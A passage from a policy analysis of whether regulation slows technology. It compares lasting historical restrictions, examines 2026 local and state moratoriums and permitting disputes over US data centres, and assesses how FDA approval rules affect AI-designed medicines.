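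Some of the examples are weak because few people wanted to buy the technology, so a government would give up very little by restricting it. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also heavy and expensive, and long-range missiles did their job better. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the view that petrol cars were more masculine and to people's desire to go touring, but poor batteries would have held electric cars back whatever buyers thought of them.

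Including unprofitable technologies in a count can make restrictions on valuable ones look much more durable than they are. Suppose governments restrict 100 technologies, 60 of which would have failed commercially anyway, and nobody bothers to overturn those 60 restrictions. If half of the other 40 are gone within 20 years, 80 of the 100 restrictions will have lasted, even though only half of those on valuable technologies did. Adding the forgotten cases that Maas worries about would make the count larger, but it wouldn't solve this problem unless someone could estimate what each technology would have been worth.

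### What the lasting restrictions had in common

| Restriction | What it cost | Could one permissive country take most of the gain? | Military importance | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on US reactors | Up to about 1% of output, mostly in health | No | Low for power stations; the navy kept its own reactors | About 50 years, now loosening |
| Modified crops in the EU | Modest, because of imports | Partly, by selling feed to Europe | None | Since 1998, now loosening |
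| Supersonic flight over the US | Unclear, probably small | No | High, but the air force was exempt | 52 years before the repeal order |
| Heritable gene editing | Small so far | Perhaps, through medical travel | None for decades | Since before the technology existed |
| British exports of machines and skills | Very large for rival countries | Yes | Indirect, through industry | About 60 years on paper, with little effect |

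The restrictions that lasted were on technologies with tolerable substitutes, such as gas power, imported soya and ordinary jets. These restrictions cost each country a small share of its income, and a permissive neighbour couldn't take much of its business. None of them seriously weakened an army. But Britain's rivals had much to gain from its machines and no equally good alternative. This supports the claim by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil that countries give up a technology only when they lose little by doing so. However, we can't tell from five cases which of these features matters most, because the successful restrictions shared nearly all of them.

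Restrictions were also easier to enforce when officials could detect what they were restricting. A reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, and people on the ground can hear a sonic boom. Britain had a harder task because it was trying to control what people knew. AI presents both situations. A large data centre is as visible as a reactor, but researchers who change employers or countries take their knowledge with them, as Slater did when he left Britain.

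AI Impacts points out that people blame a regulator who approves something harmful but rarely one who blocks something useful, which also tends to keep rules in place. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that systems of regulation are harder to change than people expect, so governments should avoid detailed AI rules until they understand the risks better. The NRC's missed deadlines support the first claim and show how long it could take to relax an AI rule after most politicians had agreed that it was a mistake.

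AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past. In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas says that countries more often gave up technologies that took a long time to develop, had uncertain rewards and earned nothing during development. Strong control by a single institution and public aversion also helped. AI companies already have large revenues and many competitors, although public aversion may be growing. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a LessWrong post that compares AI with nuclear power, says that a developer can train and release a model within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later. Politicians would see the benefits of a new model before the next election, whereas a reactor they approve today might not open until they have left office.

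## Have permits and local opposition slowed data centres?

Hundreds of American communities restricted or banned data centres in 2026. Local opposition has ended many proposals, but it has so far done little to reduce the computing capacity due to open by the end of 2027, because developers had already started building most of it. The restrictions could have a much larger effect from 2028.

### Where opponents can stop a project

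A developer first needs land whose zoning allows a data centre. If the zoning doesn't allow one, a town council or county board has to vote on changing it, usually after a public hearing, and its members depend on local residents for re-election. Opponents who lose the vote can go to court. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for the Prince William Digital Gateway, a plan for as many as 37 data centres beside a Civil War battlefield, because the county had not properly advertised the hearing.

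Favourable zoning doesn't always protect a developer either. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, about four times its assessed value, because the zoning seemed to allow data centres. According to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), Amazon filed plans for four buildings in July 2026 and gave them up in October, after residents objected and county officials disputed its reading of the zoning. Data centres provide about 39% of Loudoun's budget, but the county already has about 233 of them. Four more paying the average tax bill would have added only around $20 million a year, or 0.7% of the budget.

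The project also needs environmental permits, mostly from state agencies, for rainwater running off the construction site, water taken from rivers, waste water, and air pollution from generators. Opponents can comment on a draft permit and appeal against a final one, but the agency usually has to issue it if the application meets the legal standards.

Data centres also need a grid connection. The utility studies whether its lines can carry the extra load, and almost any large new customer now requires an upgrade, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026), an explainer from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Opponents have little influence over the engineering, but they can press state regulators to attach conditions. In May 2026 the Texas utility commission let a 760-megawatt campus draw power from a neighbouring gas plant only if the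 campus could cut its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes.

Developers sometimes win after losing a vote. Fortune (2026) reports that residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but that construction began weeks later. The developer had sued the township, claiming it had unlawfully excluded data centres, and the township settled. A small township can't easily afford a long lawsuit against a company with that much at stake.

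### The restrictions of 2026

A moratorium is a temporary official halt to an activity or to the granting of permits for it. In December 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) found local moratoriums on data centres in at least 14 states. By October 2026, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had a moratorium or a ban, according to a Scripps news group investigation carried by ABC 10 News San Diego (*Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers*, 2026). The Financial Times found more than 1,000 communities with restrictions, according to *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung* (Gerke, 2026), but that figure includes restrictions weaker than a moratorium.

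New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide halt on July 14. Until July 2027, state agencies must refuse permits for the largest proposed AI data centres unless the projects have passed a full environmental and economic review, according to EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* (2026). The threshold is 50 megawatts, and the freeze applies to permits that the state's environmental agency has discretion to refuse, according to the blog Live in the Future. Hochul's order pre-empted a stricter moratorium that the legislature had passed in June.

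On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. More than half of the measures came from citizens rather than officials, and Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the industry and its allies outspent them by about 100 to 1.

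Few of these measures were outright bans. Many cap a data centre's power demand at 25 megawatts, which is far too little for the campuses that train leading models, and some last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, is a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). In Sunbury, Ohio, more than 78% of voters backed a 25-megawatt cap that blocks a $2 billion Amazon project. Amazon hadn't planned to start building until 2028, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

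The Sunbury vote is typical in that it affects a data centre nobody had started building. State law often lets developers keep existing approvals, so a new restriction mainly affects later applicants. The National Law Review adds that sites with permits and power are becoming more valuable as new ones get harder to build. Companies that already have permits may therefore not fight very hard against a moratorium on new ones.

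### Texas

*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) projects that Texas will account for close to 30% of the data-centre capacity opening in the United States in 2028. A halt to construction there would therefore reduce new capacity more than hundreds of small-town bans would.

On August 3 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres trying to connect to the grid. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, stopped approving connections for data centres requesting 75 megawatts or more. It said it had no authority over smaller ones or over projects with their own power plants, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026). Abbott restricted many of those projects too on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres,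 including permits for on-site power.

The permit pause lasted eight weeks. For the first month, an automated system kept issuing construction permits, including permits for 17 data centres, which the agency later suspended, according to Hawking (2026) in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*.

Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium until the legislature passed new protections. Ten days later his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. By November 16 the agency was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's findings weren't due until December 10. The timing suggests that Abbott cared more about the election than the audit, and Hinojosa's campaign had predicted that he would lift the pause after the election.

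*Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze* (Kern, 2026) reports that the first permit appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, so other developers have about two months to get permits before she can impose her own moratorium. Even with permits, they may be unable to connect to the grid. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted its August pause.

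The audit could help some developers. Large customers had asked ERCOT for connections totalling 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record demand. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, enough for about 250,000 homes.) McEntush explains that developers apply at several sites for the same project and that many applicants have no customer. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first group study. With fewer speculative applications to study, engineers could get to the serious ones sooner.

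### Two counts that seem to disagree

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). Fortune gives Data Center Watch's total for all of 2025 as 48 projects worth $156 billion. The total for the second quarter of 2026 fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

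According to Gizmodo (2026), Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a company that does AI research and tests AI systems by attacking them. The company has no obvious reason to want fewer data centres. But the analyst who maintains the count specialises in political risk, and research on political risk looks more valuable when the risk looks high.

The research firm SemiAnalysis got a much smaller number by examining the projects one at a time. In October 2026 it found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in places with moratoriums, of which only 2.3 gigawatts, in three projects, were likely to open late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* explains that most moratoriums don't delay a project because they don't cover its site, they block a permit the developer already has, or they expire before the developer needs the permit.

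SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre forecasts to subscribers. That gives it a reason to be accurate, since customers would notice if the predicted data centres weren't built, but also a reason to defend a forecast of very fast growth.

SemiAnalysis's figures imply that moratoriums will delay 2.3 gigawatts, or 11% of the capacity in the areas they cover. That is 6% of the 38 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects to open nationally in 2027, or about three weeks' worth of that year's new capacity. The 6% is rough because some of the delayed capacity may not be due in 2027. It also leaves out the Texas permit pause and treats a project that opens a month late the same as one that opens two years late. In September, SemiAnalysis had put the likely delay at 1.5 gigawatts out of roughly 20, so its estimate rose by half in about a month.

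The two counts are closer than they look, partly because one is in dollars and the other in gigawatts. SpaceX's Texas project will cost $24 billion and have about 750 megawatts of on-site power. At that price, $130 billion would buy about four gigawatts. Many announced projects cost less per gigawatt, often because the price leaves out the chips, so $130 billion could represent several times that capacity. That would still be small compared with the hundreds of gigawatts developers have requested.

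A blocked project also doesn't necessarily mean that less computing capacity gets built. A developer who applies in five counties but intends to build in only one loses little when one county rejects the project, yet Data Center Watch would still count the refusal.

SemiAnalysis's forecast has the opposite weakness. It leaves out most early proposals because they lack land, equipment or a grid agreement, according to 莊 (2026), *AI數據中心泡沫破裂*, a Chinese-language summary of a report the firm published in June. The forecast therefore doesn't change when opponents block one of these proposals. If some of them would have become data centres in 2029, their loss won't show up for years. The summary cites Maine's ban as one that made almost no difference, because it affected less than five megawatts of planned capacity, but nobody can tell how many developers would have gone to Maine later.

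Some evidence suggests that opposition discourages companies at this early stage. EC&M quotes John Axelson, head of a Minnesota electrical contractor, who had a project put on hold by opponents. His firm now asks where a data centre would be and how likely it is to go ahead before spending much time on it.

### Opposition or a shortage of transformers?

Projects also run late for reasons unrelated to local opposition. Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks the progress of announced data centres, found that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), but only nine projects in its database had been cancelled. The firm expected 30 to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 to be delayed or cancelled.

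OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) lists Sightline's causes as power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment. Sims's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (2026) describes power and electrical equipment as the main causes. Neither article gives a share for each cause, so opposition explains an unknown fraction of the 30 to 50%. Without any opposition, many of the same buildings would still have waited for transformers.

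SemiAnalysis thinks Sightline's estimate of data centre delays is far too high. Sightline found that 16 gigawatts of capacity were due in 2026 but only about five were under construction, and that building usually takes 12 to 18 months. SemiAnalysis replied in June that its forecast for the large cloud companies' sites had changed by only about 1% in six months, and its forecast for rented data centres by less than 5%. It counted more than five gigawatts already under construction by just two of the large cloud companies.

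Satellite images support SemiAnalysis on this point. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) reports that developers started 38 gigawatts in the past 12 months, twice as much as in the previous 12 months. That means they started around 19 gigawatts in the year to about October 2025. Each building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, so most of those should open in 2026 or early 2027. Sightline's figure of five gigawatts is probably low because companies announce little about work in progress.

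Delays are hard to sort by cause because opponents can create a power shortage. According to The Week's *Data centers*, state regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Problems with the pipeline and air permits pushed the project back from 2026 to 2029, according to the Chinese summary. This three-year delay could correctly be recorded in a survey as either a lack of power or a permit problem.

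| Who counts | What they measure | Result | What the count can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects that local opposition blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion, in January–March 2026 | Whether the developer builds somewhere else |
| SemiAnalysis, in Tom's Hardware | Capacity in moratorium areas likely to open late | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | The Texas permit pause, and proposals that die early |
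| Sightline, in Sims | Capacity due in 2026 that faces delay or cancellation for any reason | 30–50% | Construction that companies don't publicise |
| Cleanview | Buildings that developers have started, seen from satellites | 8.4 gigawatts in July–September 2026 | The reasons for a change, and projects that never start |

### What could happen in 2028

Data-centre construction slowed in the summer of 2026, but the figures depend too much on the timing of a few large projects to show that opposition was the cause. Developers started 11.7 gigawatts of capacity in the second quarter and 8.4 in the third, a fall of 28%. In October they started 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly figure on record, and three large buildings made up more than a third of that. If developers had started those three in September, the third-quarter fall would have been 14%. Even without them, third-quarter starts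 were 55% higher than a year earlier.

The years after 2027 are less certain. Barkin and colleagues estimate that developers are already building about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets. A new restriction could still affect the remaining 8.5 gigawatts or so before construction starts. They forecast 62.2 gigawatts nationally for 2028, most of which developers haven't started building.

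Nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause on data centres, and Cleanview calculates that those states hold 41% of the country's planned capacity. Oregon has stopped issuing air and water-discharge permits to data centres until July 2027. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, supported a statewide moratorium during her campaign.

Barkin and colleagues worry most about Texas. They calculated that a freeze would run five to nine months past December if it lasted through the 2027 legislative session or until new laws took effect late that summer. Texas's share of the 2028 forecast is roughly 19 gigawatts. If new capacity arrives evenly through the year, and if the freeze delays every project by its full length, five months would push about eight gigawatts out of 2028 and nine months would push out 14, or 23% of the national total. Those are upper limits, because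 some developers already have their permits, others are getting them before January, and a project can sometimes do other work while it waits.

Many politicians want conditions on data centres instead of a pause. Of the 20 main candidates for governor in the states that Barkin and colleagues examined, nine wanted a pause and 11 wanted conditions, such as paying for grid upgrades or publishing water use. Both parties were split about evenly. Meeting conditions costs money, but rich developers can afford it, and those that expect large profits from AI would pay a lot to proceed. Conditions are therefore likely to slow the best-funded laboratories less than their smaller competitors.

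A national halt is less likely. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would stop construction and upgrades at AI data centres above 20 megawatts until Congress passed new protections. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump could still veto the bill.

### Faster federal approval

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres. In July President Trump ordered agencies to make more federal land available and to simplify environmental reviews for projects that need more than 100 megawatts or involve at least $500 million of investment.

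The Supreme Court had already made those reviews harder to challenge. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had rejected the environmental review because it didn't adequately cover the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. The majority held that the agency didn't have to study the effects of such separate projects, and that judges should largely defer to agencies on how much detail a review needs. By the same reasoning, an agency approving a power line to a data centre might not have to study pollution from a separate power station.

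This helps only when a project needs a federal decision. The National Environmental Policy Act, the law at issue in the case, binds federal agencies. A data centre on private land may need only county zoning, state permits and a utility's agreement, and neither Trump's order nor the ruling changes how a county board votes. Building on federal land can take a project largely outside local zoning, but the developer still has to find power and comply with air and water laws.

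Trump seems to recognise this limit. The day after Amazon gave up its Loudoun site, he urged developers to pay communities a "dividend" and told them to "MAKE DEALS", according to Freedom Bunker. Amazon's deal with Loudoun included $5 million for housing and 25 acres of land, but in return Amazon promised never to build data centres there.

### Gas turbines and the lawsuits they bring

A developer who can't wait for the grid can burn gas on site. Kern finds that the data centres actually being built in Texas tend to have their own power and a customer, and the SpaceX project includes 35 gas turbines. Burning gas on site avoids the wait for a grid connection but requires an air permit, and it lets opponents sue under a federal law.

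xAI's Memphis turbines show how slowly such a suit can work. In June 2025 lawyers for the NAACP gave notice that it would sue over them. The Clean Air Act makes most plaintiffs wait 60 days after giving notice, which gives the polluter or the regulator time to put things right. The county health department issued xAI's permit about two weeks later, before the NAACP could sue. Capital B traces the national movement against data centres largely to the groups that fought xAI in Memphis, so the turbines may have cost the industry more in politics than in court.

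Fines alone are unlikely to change a decision like xAI's. In 2025 the Clean Air Act allowed penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines in the Southaven complaint as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, or $1.2 billion a year. The yearly figure is 5% of the cost of the SpaceX project, and courts seldom impose the maximum. A company afraid of falling behind its rivals might pay that willingly, so the injunction the NAACP has requested is the bigger threat.

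### AI as clerk and objector

AI could speed up the reading and writing that permitting requires. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has developed PermitAI, a set of tools that search past environmental reviews and help officials sort public comments. The British government says that in trials with three councils, its Extract tool converted old planning records into usable data in about three minutes each, compared with one to two hours for a person. These savings are on single tasks and don't show that AI has made any data centre open sooner. Faster paperwork would not shorten hearings and comment periods, which have fixed lengths, or relieve a utility's shortage of electrical transformers.

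Objectors can use AI too. The Guardian reported in November 2025 on a British service called Objector, which charges £45 to scan a planning application, rank the possible grounds for objection and draft a letter. If officials have to answer every serious point, cheap objections could use up the time that AI saves them. It is too early to tell whether officials or objectors will gain more.

Officials can also turn off automated permitting. When Texas's environmental agency discovered that its electronic system had issued permits during the September pause, it shut the system down and made developers submit paper applications for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

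Opponents, too, can find it harder to collect enough valid signatures than to write a measure. In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, lawyers working with residents drafted a measure to cap data centres at 25 megawatts. The residents submitted 301 signatures, but officials accepted only 192, 20 too few. Hours before the deadline, they collected 50 more, and the measure reached the ballot with 17 valid signatures to spare. More than 76% of voters supported it.

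## Would drug approval rules hold back AI-designed medicines?

Governments apply prior approval more strictly to medicines than to almost anything else, and cures are among the most popular things AI might deliver. If public demand can loosen regulation, it should do so here. The FDA relaxed some of its rules in 2025 and 2026, but the changes save only months in a process that takes a decade or more, and two of the boldest stalled after the officials behind them left.

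### What the law requires and what biology takes

US law doesn't say how long a drug trial must last. In 1962 Congress let the FDA demand "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which the agency took to mean two well-controlled trials, according to STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*. Since 1997 the law has explicitly allowed the FDA to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can include laboratory findings or results from similar drugs.

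The law determines how much a company must find out about a drug before selling it, so Congress could let patients buy a drug while researchers were still waiting to learn whether it works. Congress couldn't shorten that wait, which depends on biology, including how fast the disease progresses.

| Step | What the law requires | What would take time anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to start | A 30-day wait, during which the FDA can stop the trial | Very little |
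| Ethics review | Approval by a board | Hospitals would probably want some review of their own |
| Phase 1, mainly on safety and dose | Evidence that the dose is reasonably safe before larger trials | Raising the dose gradually and watching for side effects |
| Phases 2 and 3, on whether the drug works | Results before the company can sell | Recruiting patients and waiting for them to recover, relapse or die |
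| Final review | FDA approval | Very little, though doctors and insurers might want someone to check the data |

The FDA can approve a drug sooner by accepting a substitute measure, such as whether tumours shrink, instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. In September 2026 it approved lirafugratinib, a drug for bile-duct cancer, on a 46% response rate among 116 patients. The trial had no comparison group, according to Heffernan's *AI is finding drugs faster*. Patients get the drug sooner, but nobody yet knows how much it extends their lives.

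### Where AI-designed drugs are waiting

By March 2026, 129 drugs developed using AI had entered human trials, according to an analysis that Heffernan cites. Whether the FDA has approved any AI-designed drug depends on the definition. Relay Therapeutics discovered lirafugratinib using machine learning and laboratory experiments, but AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) counts no AI-discovered drug with full approval as of October. The closest to approval on its list is Takeda's zasocitinib, which the FDA should decide on in early 2027. Whether zasocitinib counts as AI-discovered is also disputed, because its discoverers used physics-based simulation as well as machine learning.

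Most of these drugs are still waiting for trial results, so the FDA has nothing to review yet. One example is rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, credits AI with finding both the biological target and the molecule, and says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug. The final-phase trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main results in October 2029, so this trial alone should take about twice as long as the discovery work.

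Could the FDA approve rentosertib now? In an earlier trial, patients on the best dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but the trial mainly tested safety, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether the drug keeps people alive.

Some early evidence suggests that these drugs fail less often. According to Heffernan, 77.8% of the AI-enabled drugs succeeded in Phase 1, compared with the FDA's figure of roughly 70% for drugs in general. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that companies built around AI advance 45% of their drugs from Phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If both advantages are real, 35 of every 100 AI drugs entering trials would reach Phase 3 instead of 20. But the Phase 2 figure comes from limited data, and these companies may have picked easier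 diseases.

Some start-ups hope to predict trial results by simulating patients. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that one of them, BioinvestGPT, shared forecasts for six prominent trials with Reuters in advance and got five right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is only a promising start. BioSpace's *US government launches AI-driven programs to overhaul clinical trials* describes a federal programme, announced in the autumn of 2026, that will use such models to design trials with fewer participants. For now, most investment in AI drug discovery goes into designing molecules, where the technology works best, and much less goes into trials.

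### What the FDA changed

Under the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, announced in June 2025, the FDA aims to review a drug in one to two months instead of six or more, without changing the legal standard for approval. To qualify for a voucher, a drug has to serve a national priority, such as meeting a large medical need, lowering prices or moving manufacturing to the United States. The first approval came in December 2025, less than eight weeks after the first vouchers, but it was for making an antibiotic domestically. The FDA didn't approve a new molecule under the program until April 2026.

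By November 2026 the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs that had received vouchers, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*. The article also cites a Reuters report that the FDA had quietly shelved the voucher programme and that new applications were not advancing. The FDA says work on the programme continues. The programme also looked open to favouritism. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, notes that ten of the 22 drugs belong to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

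Cutting four months from review would shorten the 13.5-year timeline from discovery to launch by only about 2.5%. Requiring fewer trials could save more time. In February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of vaccines and biological drugs, Vinay Prasad, announced that the agency would normally require one main trial plus confirmatory evidence. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argue that scientists now understand much better how drugs work, and that a second trial can cost $30 million to $150 million and take years.

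Dropping the requirement for a second main trial would probably have less effect than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals from 2017 onwards were already most often based on one study. Cancer and rare-disease drugs often needed only one, so the change would matter mostly for common diseases, as AJMC (2026) notes. Companies also often run their two main trials at the same time, so dropping one would save money and require fewer volunteers but might not save much time.

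It is also unclear whether the one-trial default exists. Prasad left in April and Makary in May. The FDA's revised draft guidance, published in June, explains when one trial may be enough but doesn't make that the default, according to Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* (2026). The acting commissioner then told Congress that two other journal articles by the pair weren't agency policy (BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking*). A company planning a diabetes drug can't be sure that one trial will be enough, and it may well run two because a wrong guess could delay the drug by years.

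The FDA has been most flexible about treatments for very rare diseases. In February it proposed a way to approve therapies tailored to individual patients when there is a "plausible mechanism" by which they would work (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). This could help AI-designed medicines, because software might cheaply design a treatment for one person's mutation, and such a treatment can't be tested in a large randomised trial.

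Staff shortages could undo some of these gains. The FDA has lost about 20% of its workforce, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026), and it has had no permanent commissioner since May. If AI doubled the number of applications, fewer reviewers would have to handle twice as many. The latest acting head, Sara Brenner, helped oversee the voucher programme (CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*), so she may revive it.

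### Competition from China

Companies have been moving early trials to China because they finish sooner there. The FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026) says that Phase 1 trials can take up to two years in the United States but nine months in China. According to FDA figures in Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026), China overtook the United States in the number of Phase 1 trials in 2021, and by 2024 it accounted for 39% of clinical trials registered worldwide.

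The legal waiting period before a trial is shorter in America than in China, so it doesn't explain why trials move faster in China. The American wait is 30 calendar days, while China's fast-track review takes 30 working days, or about six weeks, and its older timeline was twice that. Chinese sites can recruit patients two to three times faster, partly because more of their patients haven't yet tried other treatments. American trials also lose time to ethics boards and to contracts with hospitals.

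Companies cause some of the delay themselves by sending the FDA more data than it needs, for fear that it will otherwise stop the trial. In *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026), the FDA estimates that clearer requirements could save them 6 to 12 months. A study of how long the regulator takes to decide wouldn't include this delay, even though it results from requiring prior approval.

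Competition with China is the main stated reason for the FDA's reforms to early trials. In September 2026 the agency opened a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications and the FDA reviews each part as it arrives. Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026) reports that the FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by December 18, so the pilot has no measured effect yet. The FDA keeps the 30-day wait and its power to stop a trial. Prasad and Makary don't mention China in their case for requiring fewer late trials.

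Australia goes further by letting companies start dosing volunteers within five to six weeks, with no regulator reviewing the study data beforehand, and claim a 43.5% tax rebate on their research. The FDA generally accepts early data from both countries, so companies can avoid the American rules for Phase 1, but they still need the FDA's final approval to sell in the United States.

Fear of China could also add a barrier. BioSpace's *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* reports that members of the House of Representatives who oversee the FDA's budget suggested banning Chinese data from applications to start American trials. They also told the agency to study an Australian-style system. If Congress adopted only the ban, some companies would have to repeat work they had already done in China.

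### What bent in the pandemic

COVID-19 put drug rules under much greater pressure than AI has so far. The US government's vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, got vaccines to the public within a year of the outbreak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| March 16, 2020 | Moderna's vaccine enters its first human trial |
| May 15, 2020 | President Trump announces Operation Warp Speed |
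| July 27, 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large efficacy trials |
| November 9, 2020 | Pfizer announces its first efficacy results |
| December 11 and 18, 2020 | The FDA authorises Pfizer's vaccine, then Moderna's, for emergency use |
| March 2021 | British researchers deliberately infect their first volunteer |
| August 23, 2021 | The FDA fully approves Pfizer's vaccine |

Warp Speed saved time by running steps in parallel. The government paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, which risked a lot of money but didn't endanger patients. Companies prepared their large trials while smaller ones were still running. For an emergency authorisation, the FDA only has to find that a product may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The agency took three weeks to decide on Pfizer's application.

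Covid-19 vaccines still went through large trials. Pfizer enrolled about 44,000 people and Moderna about 30,000, and half of each group got a placebo. The FDA also told companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Trump complained publicly that this would make it harder to release a vaccine before the November 2020 election, but the agency kept the rule. The United States also didn't follow Russia, which had approved its own vaccine in August before starting its large trial.

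Pfizer's main result came from 170 infections, 162 of them in the placebo group. If the virus had spread a tenth as fast, the company would have needed about ten times as long or ten times as many volunteers to record the same number of infections.

Infecting people on purpose would have avoided that problem. In the British trial, about half of the unvaccinated volunteers who received the virus became infected. At that rate, a trial with 25 vaccinated and 25 unvaccinated people would produce about 13 infections in the unvaccinated group and perhaps one in the vaccinated group, if the vaccine was 95% effective. But the British researchers didn't start until vaccines were already in use. They gave the virus to only 36 healthy young adults and didn't test a vaccine. A vaccine trial with 50 such volunteers also couldn't have detected rare side effects or shown whether the vaccine protected old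 people.

The government still required efficacy trials during an emergency that was killing hundreds of Americans a day, but it responded by spending heavily and reviewing data very quickly. IntuitionLabs' *FDA National Priority Voucher Guide* says that FDA leaders had Warp Speed in mind when they created the vouchers. The vouchers copied the fast review but not the spending, and it would be hard to give hundreds of AI-designed drugs the money and attention that a few vaccines got in 2020.

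### Do lighter rules produce more inventions?

Countries with strict regulators differ from those with lenient ones in many other ways, which makes the effect of approval rules hard to isolate. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, avoids this problem by studying medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes. Class III devices usually need clinical evidence, and companies spend an average of $75 million bringing one through the FDA, according to a survey. Class II devices usually only have to be similar to something already on sale, and the average is $24 million. Class I devices generally need no review before sale.

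The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less strictly regulated class, often after long and unpredictable delays. Rogers measured how patents and applications changed after each move, and compared this with the change over the same years in similar devices that the FDA hadn't moved. For example, ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) describes how new daily-wear soft contact lenses multiplied after the FDA moved them to Class II, while the number of new extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III, hardly changed.

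Moving a device type from Class III to Class II increased patents and FDA applications by 140 to 315%. Small and inexperienced companies responded most. Serious injuries and malfunctions rose slightly, but the rise could be due to chance. When the FDA moved devices from Class II to Class I, patents rose only modestly, but serious incidents fell. Rogers thinks incidents fell partly because companies lost a legal defence that came with FDA clearance, and so took more care to avoid lawsuits.

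The economist Matthew Fiedler, discussing an earlier draft, calculated that a move to Class II added 2.3 new devices a year to a starting rate of 0.5, which is a large percentage increase but a small number of devices (Fiedler, in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*). He also described the safety results for those moves as mixed and somewhat noisy.

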